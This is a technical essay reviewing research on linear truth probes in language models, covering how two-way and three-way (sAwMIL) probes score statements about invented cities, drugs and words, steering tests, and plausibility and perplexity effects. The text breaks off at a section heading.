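Probes usually classified statements about invented cities as false, but chat training reversed this in three models. Gemma-7B went from 95% false to 90% true, and Llama-3.2-3B went from 98% false to 73% true. Gemma-2-9B changed similarly. The probes for the base and chat versions were trained on the same statements, so an accidental imbalance in those statements, such as better-known cities in the true ones, can't by itself explain the reversal. The two versions must also differ in how they represent the statements or in which layer works best.

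The result also depends on the subject of the claim and the type of probe. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, most claims about invented cities were classified as true and most claims about invented words as false. In Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe classified 66% of the claims about the same invented cities as true, supervised PCA 70%, and TTPD 2%. The researchers read each probe at the layer where it performed best, so the three may have drawn on different stages of the model's processing. But a user who trained only one of them would have no reason to expect the others to disagree.

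These results are hard to read as degrees of belief, because coherent degrees of belief in a claim and its negation can't both be near 0 or both be near 1. The statements about invented cities are half affirmed and half negated, and the researchers kept each statement and its negation in the same part of the data. If a probe classifies 98% of these statements as false, it must classify at least 95% of each kind as false, even allowing for rounding. TTPD in Llama-3-8B thus classifies both "Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Staakess is not located in Marbate" as false, while in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B it classifies both as true.

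Supervised PCA produced a different pattern for invented words, classifying between 28% and 51% of the statements as true and between 42% and 65% as false, depending on the model. Nearly all of these classifications are errors by the researchers' labels, but some may be reasonable. Two random nouns are rarely synonyms, so a model that has never seen either word should assign low credence to "Kharter is a synonym of a greging" and high credence to its negation. A probe that read those credences perfectly would classify about half the statements as true and half as false. The published tables combine affirmed and negated statements, so they don't show whether the results follow this pattern, its reverse, or chance.

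### Where abstention partly works

TTPD in Llama3-Med42-8B, one of the two biomedical models, gave the best abstention result. It abstained on 87% of statements about invented drugs, but on only 22% of true and 16% of false statements about real ones. The rates for real drugs matter because a weak probe abstains often on everything. In Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, the other biomedical model, TTPD abstained on 36% of statements about invented drugs, but also on 33% of true and 27% of false statements about real ones, so its abstentions are weak evidence of whether a drug exists.

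The probe's success on invented drugs in Llama3-Med42-8B seems to depend on how its particular direction lies relative to the activations for those drugs, and not just on whether the model knows enough pharmacology to recognise a fake one. Supervised PCA abstained on only 11% of the same statements in the same model and classified 65% as false. TTPD classified 82% of the statements about invented words as false in this model.

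Supervised PCA abstained on 57% of statements about invented cities in both Gemma-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B, but on about 10% of statements about real cities. In Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe abstained on 42% of statements about invented cities, 10% of true statements and 7% of false ones. Abstention sometimes separates invented subjects from real ones, but neither the type of probe nor its accuracy on real facts predicts when it will.

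### Asking the model instead

Researchers could skip the probe and ask the model whether a statement is true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier findings that, on factual statements, probes and model outputs sometimes disagree and the probes tend to be more accurate. For invented subjects, asking may have an advantage, because the question can include "neither" as an option.

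Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave each model a multiple-choice question with numbered answers and no worked examples (zero-shot prompting), then measured the probability the model assigned to each number. One answer stood for true, one for false and two for "neither". Two more were nonsensical, to check that the model was following the instructions. They recorded an abstention if most of the probability went to the nonsensical answers or to something that was not an answer.

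Most models strongly favored one label. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B chose "false" for 95% of statements about invented words, but also for 39% of true statements about real ones. The chat version of Mistral-7B chose "neither" for 90% of statements about invented cities, but also for half the false statements about real cities, and it chose "false" for only 9% of those. The base versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B never gave a usable answer about cities. Small changes to the instructions, such as replacing "correct" with "true" or reordering the options, sometimes changed the results considerably.

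The chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B did much better on cities. It recognised 93% of true statements and 98% of false ones, and it chose "neither" for 71% of statements about invented cities. The three two-way probes on the same model abstained on only 1% to 7% of the statements about invented cities. So the model had information that separates invented cities from real ones and could use it in an answer, but that information rarely led the two-way probes to abstain. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because the prompt offers "neither" as an answer and two-way probes are trained without examples of it.

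The models' answers also complicate the earlier point about coherence. When asked about invented words, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B chose "false" 94% of the time. Since about half the statements are negated, it must have rejected most claims in both their affirmative and negated forms. It may have used "false" to mean that something was wrong with the sentence rather than that its opposite was true. A probe that scores both forms as false could be detecting a similar rejection in the activations. The score would then reflect more than accidental geometry, though it would still not be a credence. This explanation fits less well where the probe classifies both forms as true.

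### A spurious proxy, or a probe outside its range?

The mean-difference probe gives invented statements confident scores instead of abstaining. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer from this that the probe relies on spurious proxies, features that merely accompany truth in the training data.

The errors on invented cities don't seem enough to show that the probe measures something other than truth. A probe could track truth well among statements the model knows about and still give arbitrary scores to activations unlike any in the probe's training data, just as a kitchen thermometer that is accurate up to 100 degrees may give nonsense in a furnace. On this view, the errors show where the probe stops working but reveal little about what it measures on real cities.

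A steering experiment from the same study gives this alternative some support. The researchers took unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in" and shifted the activation of the last token along a probe's direction. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending, compared with a random ending of the same length. A direction that affected all endings equally would fail this test. With the larger of two shifts, TTPD's direction had a significantly different effect on correct and random endings in 40 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 41 for the three-way probe the researchers recommend. TTPD's scores for invented cities are among the most extreme, yet the models apparently use something close to its direction when completing factual sentences.

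Steering can't settle the matter, though. The test counts any significant difference, even one opposite to the expected effect. Marks and Tegmark also found that a direction learned from likely and unlikely text can have a large effect on a model's output, so TTPD's direction might be a proxy that the model happens to use.

There is a stronger case that the mean-difference probe tracks a proxy. Its direction passed the steering test in only 24 of the 48 combinations, and it transferred poorly between subjects. Mean-difference probes trained on cities had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.22 on drugs and words. On this measure, perfect classification scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

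That figure needs a benchmark because the test sets include invented subjects. Suppose an ideal two-way probe classifies every real statement correctly, never abstains and splits the invented ones evenly between true and false. Based on the number of statements in each dataset, it would score about 0.77 on drugs and 0.51 on words, or 0.64 on average. The mean-difference probe scores so far below this that it must also be misclassifying many statements about real drugs and words. This could be because it was trained on cities, but a probe that works only on its training subject is of little use as a general test of truth.

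In Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe also gave confident scores to opening words such as "the city of", before the sentence had made a claim. When the researchers applied the probe to every token and kept the highest score, it classified every statement about a city as true, including false statements and those about invented places. Keeping the highest score favours "true", so this is a harsh test, but it shows how readily the probe gives high scores to text that makes no claim.

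Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also give a milder conclusion, that these directions partly reflect truth but are mixed with other correlations. This fits the evidence better than the view that the directions are only a proxy, and it is also what we would expect from the geometry of the mean-difference probe. Statements about real but increasingly obscure towns would provide a sharper test, because the correct labels stay available while familiarity falls. If the scores for true and false statements both rose or both fell as the towns became more obscure, the direction would reflect familiarity as well as truth.

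### How far the results extend

Invented names stand in for facts that the model never learned. The researchers say that others still need to check how well this substitution works, and they suggest using events from after a model's training data ends. A model has never seen "Staakess", but it may well have seen the name of an obscure Moroccan town in a list or on a map without learning anything else about it. Fictional places are different because a model may have read a great deal about them.

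The statements are also very simple English sentences that each relate two things and use only "not" for negation. The 1,752 statements about invented cities reuse 219 city names and 138 country names, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,752 unrelated statements would. None of the statements is a forecast or a political claim, and those usually have familiar subjects even when the answer is unfamiliar.

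All 16 models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A larger model might represent unfamiliar names more distinctly, and the answers from Qwen-2.5-14B are slight evidence of this, but that would not necessarily improve a two-way probe. If the larger model placed invented cities further from real ones along a direction that overlaps with the probe's, the probe's classifications could become even more confident.

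## Probes trained with a third label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes on "neither" statements as well as true and false ones, using a method called sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning). They tested it on the same 16 models and three datasets as the two-way probes. In every model, sAwMIL labelled at least 94% of the statements about invented subjects "neither", while the two-way probes rarely abstained on more than half of them. It is less clear what sAwMIL detects in those statements.

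### A sentence as a bag of activations

The two-way probes were trained only on the last token. This assumes that whatever the model computed about the claim is still present at the full stop, and that the user knows where the claim ends. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a question after one statement, the mean-difference probe's output changed from "false" at the full stop to "true" at the question mark.

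sAwMIL uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement, which together form a bag. In multiple-instance learning, labels belong to bags and not to the items inside them. A positive bag contains at least one positive item, but nobody knows which, and a negative bag contains none.

If each word and the full stop count as one token, the bag for the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia." holds eight activations. The words "The city of Riga is in" can't be judged true or false yet, so the researchers mark only "Latvia" and the full stop as tokens where a judgment is possible. Every statement in the training data has this marking.

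The method trains three probes, each of which separates one label from the other two. For the "is-true" probe, the Riga statement is a positive bag, and all false and "neither" statements are negative bags. For the "is-false" and "is-neither" probes, the Riga statement is a negative bag. Each probe goes through three stages of training.

The first stage is a variant of the support vector machine, or SVM. An ordinary SVM is trained to give positive items scores of at least +1 and negative items scores of at most −1, using weights w and a constant b. The gap between these boundaries has width 2/|w|, so training keeps |w| small to make the gap wide, and adds a penalty for each item on the wrong side of its boundary.

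Bunescu and Mooney adapted this in 2007 to bags in which only a few items matter. Every token of a negative statement still has to score −1 or less; the software documentation, sawmil's *Sparse MIL*, describes this as giving each such token a bag of its own. For a positive statement with n tokens, the requirement applies only to the average:

average score ≥ (2 − n)/n

This is the average when one token scores +1 and all the others score −1. For the Riga statement it is −6/8, or −0.75. The first stage then minimises

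½|w|² + C × (average shortfall of negative tokens) + C × (average shortfall of positive bags)

where a shortfall is the amount by which a token or bag misses its requirement, and C sets how much shortfalls matter compared with a wide gap.

The second stage uses these scores to guess which tokens made the positive bags positive. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | The | city | of | Riga | is | in | Latvia | . |
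|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage score | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| New label | − | − | − | − | − | − | + | + |

The method pools the scores of all tokens from all positive bags and keeps the top fraction, η, which the user chooses according to how many tokens are likely to matter. In their software package *sAwMIL*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) set η to 0.95 for an example in which every item in a bag is relevant. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2, and "Riga", "Latvia" and the full stop all score above it. "Riga" still gets a negative label because it comes before the claim is settled.

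Because the cutoff applies to the whole pool, a true statement has no positive token if all its tokens score low. This could help the probe ignore true statements that the model never learned, but the procedure doesn't check whether the ignored statements are ones the model never learned.

The third stage discards the bags and trains an ordinary SVM on individual tokens with their new labels, along with all the tokens from negative statements. This produces a linear probe that can score any token. Since a bag is positive if any item in it is, the natural score for a whole sentence is its highest token score.

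### From three scores to a prediction set

The three probes produce scores on different scales. A softmax regression rescales them and converts them to probabilities that add up to 1. If s is the score from the probe for label k, then

z_k = a_k·s + b_k, and p_k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over the three labels)

where the regression learns a_k and b_k from labelled statements. Suppose the rescaled scores for the Riga statement are 2 for "true", −1 for "false" and −2 for "neither". The probabilities are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

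A conformal step follows, as it did for the two-way probes, but with a nonconformity score designed for several labels:

nonconformity of label y = (1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

The Riga statement has a nonconformity of 0.06 for "true", 0.94 for "false" and 0.96 for "neither". A label stays in the prediction set if more than about 10% of the calibration statements have a nonconformity at least that high under their own correct labels. If the probe is accurate, very few calibration statements reach 0.94, so "false" and "neither" drop out. "True" also drops out if no more than about 10% of the calibration statements reach 0.06. The set is then empty and the probe abstains, even though "true" was by far the most probable label.

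A two-way probe can indicate "neither" only by abstaining. sAwMIL has a separate "neither" label, which it assigns only when that label is more probable than both "true" and "false", so abstaining and answering "neither" are different outcomes.

The conformal step also explains why sAwMIL abstained on 9% to 19% of true and false statements about real cities, depending on the model, although it rarely misclassified one. At an error level of 0.1, this step removes the correct label from about a tenth of all statements. Statements about invented cities were so easy for the probe to classify that almost all of these removals affected statements about real cities.

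Even with a third label, a probe can give one label a probability near 1 for a statement whose activations are unlike any in the training data, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the three z values. The coverage guarantee now extends to statements about invented subjects like those in the calibration set, but still not to forecasts.

### How much better is it?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained a multiclass SVM. Like sAwMIL, it combines three probes with a softmax, but it learns only from last tokens and never abstains. Both were trained on "neither" statements, so comparing them shows what sAwMIL's bags and conformal step add.

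The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient across models, where a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The left half shows each probe's scores on the subject it was trained on, and the right half shows its scores on the other two. Each average covers 16 models, except the SVM's average for cities, which covers 15.

| Probe | Cities | Drugs | Words | Trained on cities, tested on others | Trained on drugs, tested on others | Trained on words, tested on others |
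|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Supervised PCA | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Multiclass SVM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, without abstentions | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The last row, where sAwMIL has a clear lead, especially on new subjects, leaves out every statement on which sAwMIL abstained. When sAwMIL has to answer everything, the SVM is slightly better on familiar subjects, and sAwMIL is better on new ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, where the SVM's averages have standard errors of about 0.02. Abstaining on hard cases is useful, but a fair test would let the SVM abstain on the same number of statements.

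Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad state that sAwMIL outperformed the SVM in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, but that figure depends heavily on how they tested the SVM. In their tables, sAwMIL is ahead in all 48 when each probe scores every token in a sentence. When the probes score only the last token, the SVM is ahead for 9 of the 16 models on the words dataset, even with sAwMIL's abstentions excluded.

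sAwMIL has an advantage over the SVM in the whole-sentence test. On new subjects, the SVM's averages fell to 0.24, 0.37 and 0.40 when it scored every token, while sAwMIL's did not change. The SVM was trained without any tokens from the middle of a sentence, and it sometimes gave high scores to words that make no claim. sAwMIL's training data included thousands of these mid-sentence tokens, all labelled negative. This makes it the better choice for running text, where nobody has marked where each claim ends.

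It isn't clear how much of this robustness comes from multiple-instance learning. The researchers already specify which part of each statement can carry a verdict. A plain SVM could use the same information if trained on all tokens, with those after "is in" as positives and the rest as negatives. None of the six methods in the comparison does this, so the contribution of the first two stages is unknown.

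Much of the gap between the three-way and two-way probes comes from the third label. The ideal two-way probe from the earlier comparison, which never abstains, would score 0.66 on cities. The mean-difference probe scored 0.68, so it had little room to improve without a better way to recognise invented cities. On real drugs, the two kinds of probe confused true and false statements at similar rates. In Llama-3-8B, sAwMIL classified 9% of true statements as false and 11% of false ones as true, while the mean-difference probe misclassified 12% and 11%.

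Training on more varied material helped sAwMIL probes transfer to other subjects. Probes trained on words, which cover many topics, did better than probes trained on cities. Transfer was also better on average in chat models (0.77) than in base models (0.68), though Gemma-7B was an exception.

### The angle between "true" and "false"

A two-way probe has one direction, so moving away from "true" always means moving towards "false". sAwMIL learns separate is-true and is-false directions, which would have a cosine similarity of −1 if they were exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the similarity was above −1, and that sAwMIL's directions were less opposed than the SVM's. They conclude that language models encode truth and falsehood as related concepts rather than as two ends of one axis.

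The paper also reports the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 if both lie on a single line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. The rank was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the SVM.

Two directions with an effective rank of 1.93 can be substantially opposed rather than almost perpendicular, because effective rank rises quickly as directions move off a single line. By the usual formula, two equally long directions have an effective rank of 1.93 when the angle between them is 120°, which is a cosine similarity of −0.5. A value of 1.73 corresponds to about 145°.

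The training setup might also produce an angle of 120° if the model encoded truth on a single axis. Suppose the average activations for true, false and "neither" statements form an equilateral triangle. Truth then runs along the line from the "false" corner to the "true" corner. But the is-true probe has to separate true statements from both other groups, so its direction runs from the midpoint between "false" and "neither" to the "true" corner. Likewise, the is-false direction runs from the midpoint between "true" and "neither" to the "false" corner. Both directions point partly away from "neither", and the angle between them is exactly 120°.

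Real activations won't form such a neat triangle, so the match with 1.93 may be a coincidence. Still, directions trained against a shared third group need not be opposites, however the model represents truth. sAwMIL also trains both probes against the early tokens of sentences, which gives their directions something else in common and could explain why they are less opposed than the SVM's.

One could check this by replacing the "neither" statements with text irrelevant to truth, such as recipes, and measuring the angle again. If the angle stayed near 120°, the geometry would be a product of one-against-all training. If it moved close to 180°, there would be a better case that "neither" statements have a special relation to true and false ones.

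### What the steering test measures

The steering results given earlier were counts of the combinations of model and dataset that showed a significant effect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also measured the size of the effect.

For "The city of Riga is in", they shifted the activation of "in" once forwards and once backwards along a probe's direction. The larger of the two shifts they tried was three times the standard deviation of the probe's scores on calibration data. Each time, they recorded the change in the log-probability of "Latvia" and of the random ending. The effect specific to the correct ending is

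(forward change − backward change for "Latvia") − (forward change − backward change for the random ending)

Suppose the forward shift raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and the backward shift lowers it by 0.4, while the random ending changes by +0.3 and −0.2. The difference between the two shifts is 1.0 for "Latvia" and 0.5 for the random ending, so the effect is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers then divided the effect by the standard deviation of the variation left over after fitting these averages, and took the absolute value. If that standard deviation were 1.2, the normalised effect would be about 0.42.

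| Direction | Normalised effect at the larger shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 |
| Multiclass SVM, is-true | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 |
| Mean-difference | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 |

These results support the view that the mean-difference direction has little to do with how models complete factual sentences. They don't show that sAwMIL's direction is better than TTPD's, because the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

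The test is weaker evidence about truth than it may seem, because it compares the correct ending with random tokens rather than comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia". A direction that made any sensible country more likely than random text would pass, even if it didn't favour the right country. Like the earlier count, the measure also ignores the sign of the effect. Comparing the correct country with a wrong one and keeping the sign would fix both problems.

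The more important limitation for the third label is that the researchers steered only along the is-true directions of the two three-way probes, never along an is-neither direction. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that models use the information the is-neither probe reads.

### Missing support or unfamiliar names?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that language models encode a third type of signal, distinct from true and false, which they interpret as a lack of support for either a statement or its negation. The classification results show that activations for statements about invented subjects differ consistently from those for other statements. But every "neither" statement in the training data contained made-up names and no true or false statement did, so the probe could succeed by detecting odd names.

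The comparison with two-way probes is also less informative because sAwMIL was trained on hundreds of statements about invented subjects and the two-way probes were trained on none. Its success shows that a probe can learn to identify such statements, but not that two-way probes had missed a signal about truth.

The simplest odd-name explanation, that the is-neither probe responds to every strange name, doesn't fit the training procedure. In "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", the tokens of "Staakess" come before the claim is settled, so they count as negative examples. Only "Marbate" and what follows can be positive. A probe that responded to every strange name would therefore make many errors in training. It could still respond to a strange name in the position of the answer, or to the second strange name in a sentence.

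The probe may even recognise particular names. The researchers kept each pair of names within one part of the data, but the same name can occur in several pairs. Each invented country name appears in about six affirmative statements on average, so most invented countries in the test set probably also appeared in training. Recognising names can't be the main explanation for the results on invented words, because those words repeat much less and sAwMIL still labelled 95% to 98% of the statements containing them "neither".

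Transfer between subjects doesn't settle the question either. The same kind of random procedure generated the invented cities, drugs and words, so a probe that detects odd names could transfer, just as one that detects missing support could.

The best evidence against the missing-support explanation comes from statements about real drugs. Llama-3.2-3B is a small model and probably never learned many of the facts in the drug dataset. In this model, sAwMIL misclassified about a tenth of the true and false statements about real drugs and abstained on about another fifth. If it detected missing support, it should have labelled many of these statements "neither". It gave that label to at most 1% of them, and to no more than 2% in any of the 16 models.

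The training labels would encourage this. A true statement about an obscure drug is labelled "true" whether or not the model ever learned the fact, so the is-neither probe is penalised for responding to it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for assuming that human labels match what a model knows. They give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false but may be neither true nor false for a model that never encountered Bissau in training. Yet they make the same assumption when they label statements about real subjects. The relabelling stage can only partly correct this, because it can withhold the "true" label from a token but can't turn a true statement into a "neither" example.

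Some statements would separate the two explanations, because the explanations predict different labels for them.

| Test statement | If the probe detects missing support | If it detects an odd name as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Staakess is located in France" | "Neither" | "True" or "false" |
| "Riga is located in Marbate" | "False", since the model knows Riga is in Latvia | "Neither" |
| A real but obscure town paired with a real country | "Neither", if the model never learned the fact | "True" or "false" |
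| "Staakess is located in Marbate", after a passage that establishes this | "True" | "Neither" |

The statement about the obscure town is the most direct test, but the researcher would first need evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, for instance that its answers to differently worded questions are no better than chance. The mixed statements need no such check, but they differ from anything in the probe's training data, so a surprising result might only mean that the probe is unreliable on such statements.

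A classifier given only the spelling of the names would show how much of the is-neither result can be reproduced without a language model. Keeping each invented name in only one split of the data would prevent the probe from relying on recognizing particular names, and matching real and invented names for familiarity would help control for the general oddness of invented names. Researchers could also test what each model can answer and relabel the probe's training data so that real facts the model doesn't know become "neither" examples.

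All these tests concern what the probe detects. To test whether the model uses the same information, a researcher could steer along the is-neither direction while the model answers questions about cities. If the direction represents missing support, steering towards "neither" should make the model more likely to answer "I don't know" when asked where Riga is, and steering away should make it more likely to name a country for Staakess. If the direction only marks odd names, steering might instead change how the model spells or repeats the name, without changing how likely it is to answer.

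## Plausibility, familiarity and separate signals of not knowing

When the model has no fact for a truth probe to detect, something else in the activation determines the score, possibly how plausible the sentence looks as text or what answer the model would output. Researchers have also used separate probes to find signals of whether the model has the relevant information at all.

### A probe trained on plausibility alone

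Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" to check that their truth probes weren't just detecting probable text. They had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each with either the token the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. The passages, which include the start of a market report on sweaters and a programmer's request for help with a web framework, aren't factual statements, so a probe trained to tell the two kinds of ending apart can learn only from likelihood.

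This probe's accuracy depended on whether the true statements were also the likely ones. For statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", truth and log-probability had a correlation of 0.95, and the probe was accurate. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89. As noted earlier, the probe did worse than chance on reversals of this kind.

These results concern settled facts, which Marks and Tegmark chose because their models were very likely to understand them. A truth probe that gives plausibility a small weight will still track truth on such statements. On a claim the model knows nothing about, the truth part contributes almost nothing, so plausibility may determine the score despite its small weight, as familiarity did in the earlier geometric example. A probe can therefore measure mostly plausibility on unknown claims even if it measures plausibility poorly on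 settled facts. One could test this by scoring obscure claims with both a truth probe and a "likely" probe and checking whether the scores correlate.

The steering results also suggest that plausibility and truth are partly separate. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction from "likely" had 0.68 of the full effect when used to push false statements towards true, but only 0.27 when used to push true statements towards false. The direction from statements about cities and their negations had 0.81 and 0.95 of the full effect, respectively. Marks and Tegmark leave open why the "likely" direction can steer the model well even though it classifies statements badly.

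Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, reused the dataset with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one mean-difference probe on ordinary activations and another on what they call centroids. A centroid lists, for each number entering a component of the model, how much the sum of the component's outputs would change if that number changed slightly:

centroid = Jᵀ1

where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and 1 is a list of ones. An activation shows where an input lies, while a centroid shows what the component does to inputs near it. The centroid probe transferred better to Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, and Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the act of outputting a truthful statement.

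This doesn't obviously follow. The training labels contained only likelihood, so better transfer might mean that likelihood and truth are more entangled in centroids than in activations. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring accuracy on statements where the likely version is usually false.

### Resemblance to the training text

A broader kind of plausibility is how much a sentence resembles what the model read in training. Researchers usually estimate it with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

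perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* raised the perplexity of statements without changing their meaning, for instance by adding typos or inverting the word order. The researchers then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance couldn't come from reusing probes trained on the original wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes at first separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the ranking measure used earlier for medical facts) of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, about as steeply for exam questions that the model could answer correctly in their original wording.

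This is good evidence that unusual wording stops the score from tracking truth, but weaker evidence that the score tracks plausibility instead. AUROC measures how much the scores of true and false statements overlap, not where on the scale those scores fall. It would be 0.5 whether every altered statement scored 0.1 or every one scored 0.9. Perplexity also doesn't explain all of the decline in AUROC. Machine translation into French and Spanish reduced AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would predict, and AUROC held up better on some exam topics with high perplexity than on topics with low perplexity.

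Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, measured perplexity on invented claims directly, though without a truth probe. They trained a small model only on Classical Chinese and gave it 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that attached an invented deed to a real event. In one prompt from the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which did happen, and then presents the art of flying. The average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with an invented deed.

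If this carries over to cities, "Riga is located in Marbate" could be less plausible to a model than "Staakess is located in Marbate", because a familiar name creates expectations and the rest of the sentence violates them. Chen and colleagues favour this explanation for their results. But a claim about flying is also stranger than one about a fictional military campaign, and that may account for some of the gap.

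They repeated the comparison with English and Japanese models. In the English GPT-2 family, the ratio of average perplexity on invented history to that on real history grew from 1.70 in the smallest model to 2.51 in the largest. In the two smallest Japanese models, invented history had the lower average perplexity, though the difference was not significant. Plausibility therefore depends partly on the model.

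### Can plausibility explain the reversals?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that probes classified almost all of the same statements about invented cities as false in some models and as true in others. If probes track plausibility, the simplest explanation is that the statements are implausible to the first group of models and plausible to the second. The Japanese results make this conceivable, but it seems unlikely for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, because chat training would have to make "Staakess" and "Marbate" look more natural than the real names in the probe's training data.

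A better explanation is that both versions represent the statements as implausible, but their probes give plausibility weights with opposite signs. Negation reverses the link between plausibility and truth, and about half the training statements are negated, so the correlation is weak across the whole training set. A small difference between two models could then determine whether a probe scores plausible text higher or lower. On this account, plausibility is part of the cause, but it doesn't determine whether a probe classifies the statements as true or false.

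Differences in plausibility between models also can't explain a reversal within Llama-3-8B, where the three types of probe disagreed about the same invented cities. The model assigns each sentence one probability, regardless of which probe someone trains. I think plausibility can explain at most why invented statements lie far from the probe's zero point, not which side they fall on.

A researcher could easily check the sign-flip account by correlating the scores of invented statements with their perplexity, separately for each model and probe. If the correlation changes sign wherever the verdict does, the account is probably right. If there is no correlation, a feature such as the familiarity of the names is a more likely explanation.

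### When the claim is the model's own guess

Probes can also score answers that the model has just given. These answers are usually plausible to the model, since it produced them.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that the model should have been able to recognise as wrong. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, contradicted it. They then let the model continue from its answer and recorded whether it took the answer back. Llama-3.1-8B took back 26% of its wrong answers on one dataset and 15% on another. The lowest rate among the three main models was 1.5%.

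For each model, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three other question sets. The probes did poorly at separating the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but low scores were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. They conclude that the probes measure the model's momentary belief, which can conflict with what it has stored.

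Steering experiments support this. Pushing the activation at the end of an answer towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing it the other way nearly stopped retractions. The direction doesn't help a model find its errors, though. In a version of the test that kept Llama-3.1-8B from stopping right after its answer, the push towards "incorrect" made it retract 97% of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it retracted were correct.

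"Belief" may be too strong a word for a state that differs from what the model would output a moment later in a new conversation. The results fit the endorsement reading at least as well, because the score tracks whether the model stands by its answer in the current context. On either reading, the results count against the view that the score measures truth wherever the model has learned it, because the model had learned where Clinton was born and the score often didn't reflect it.

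These models had the relevant knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also examines errors where the model had little relevant knowledge. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago. Given the same prompt about the little-known Brenda Johnston, it may answer "Portland" without drawing on any knowledge of her.

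To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as associated, meaning driven by an association, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

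Cheang and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. If truth probes work this way, a low score for an obscure claim means that the model recalled nothing, which a two-way probe has to report as "false". A simpler possibility is that the detectors respond to how famous the subject is. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most popular. Recall also can't fully explain the scores from probes trained on written statements, because those probes did not score invented cities as false in every model.

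In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on what probes rely on when a model lacks knowledge. They trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to the answer. Some of the probes' verdicts flipped, which shows that they had depended on the question. Others stayed the same, and hardly changed even when the model processed the answer without the question. This second kind of verdict was more common for less popular subjects and for questions the model tended to get wrong. So when the model lacks knowledge, the verdict seems to depend only on the text of the answer, which is close to what the plausibility reading predicts.

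Part of this pattern could come from the way they sorted the verdicts. If blocking the question makes the probe score most answers as wrong, an answer it already scored as wrong can't flip, so it will count as independent of the question. Wrong answers are mostly about obscure subjects. Another experiment reduces this worry. Luo and colleagues used only correct answers and replaced key words in the question with words from an unrelated one, so that the answer no longer fitted. Verdicts that hadn't flipped when the question was blocked flipped much less often here too. This supports the split between the two kinds of verdict, but doesn't test the link with obscure subjects.

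### Reading ignorance directly

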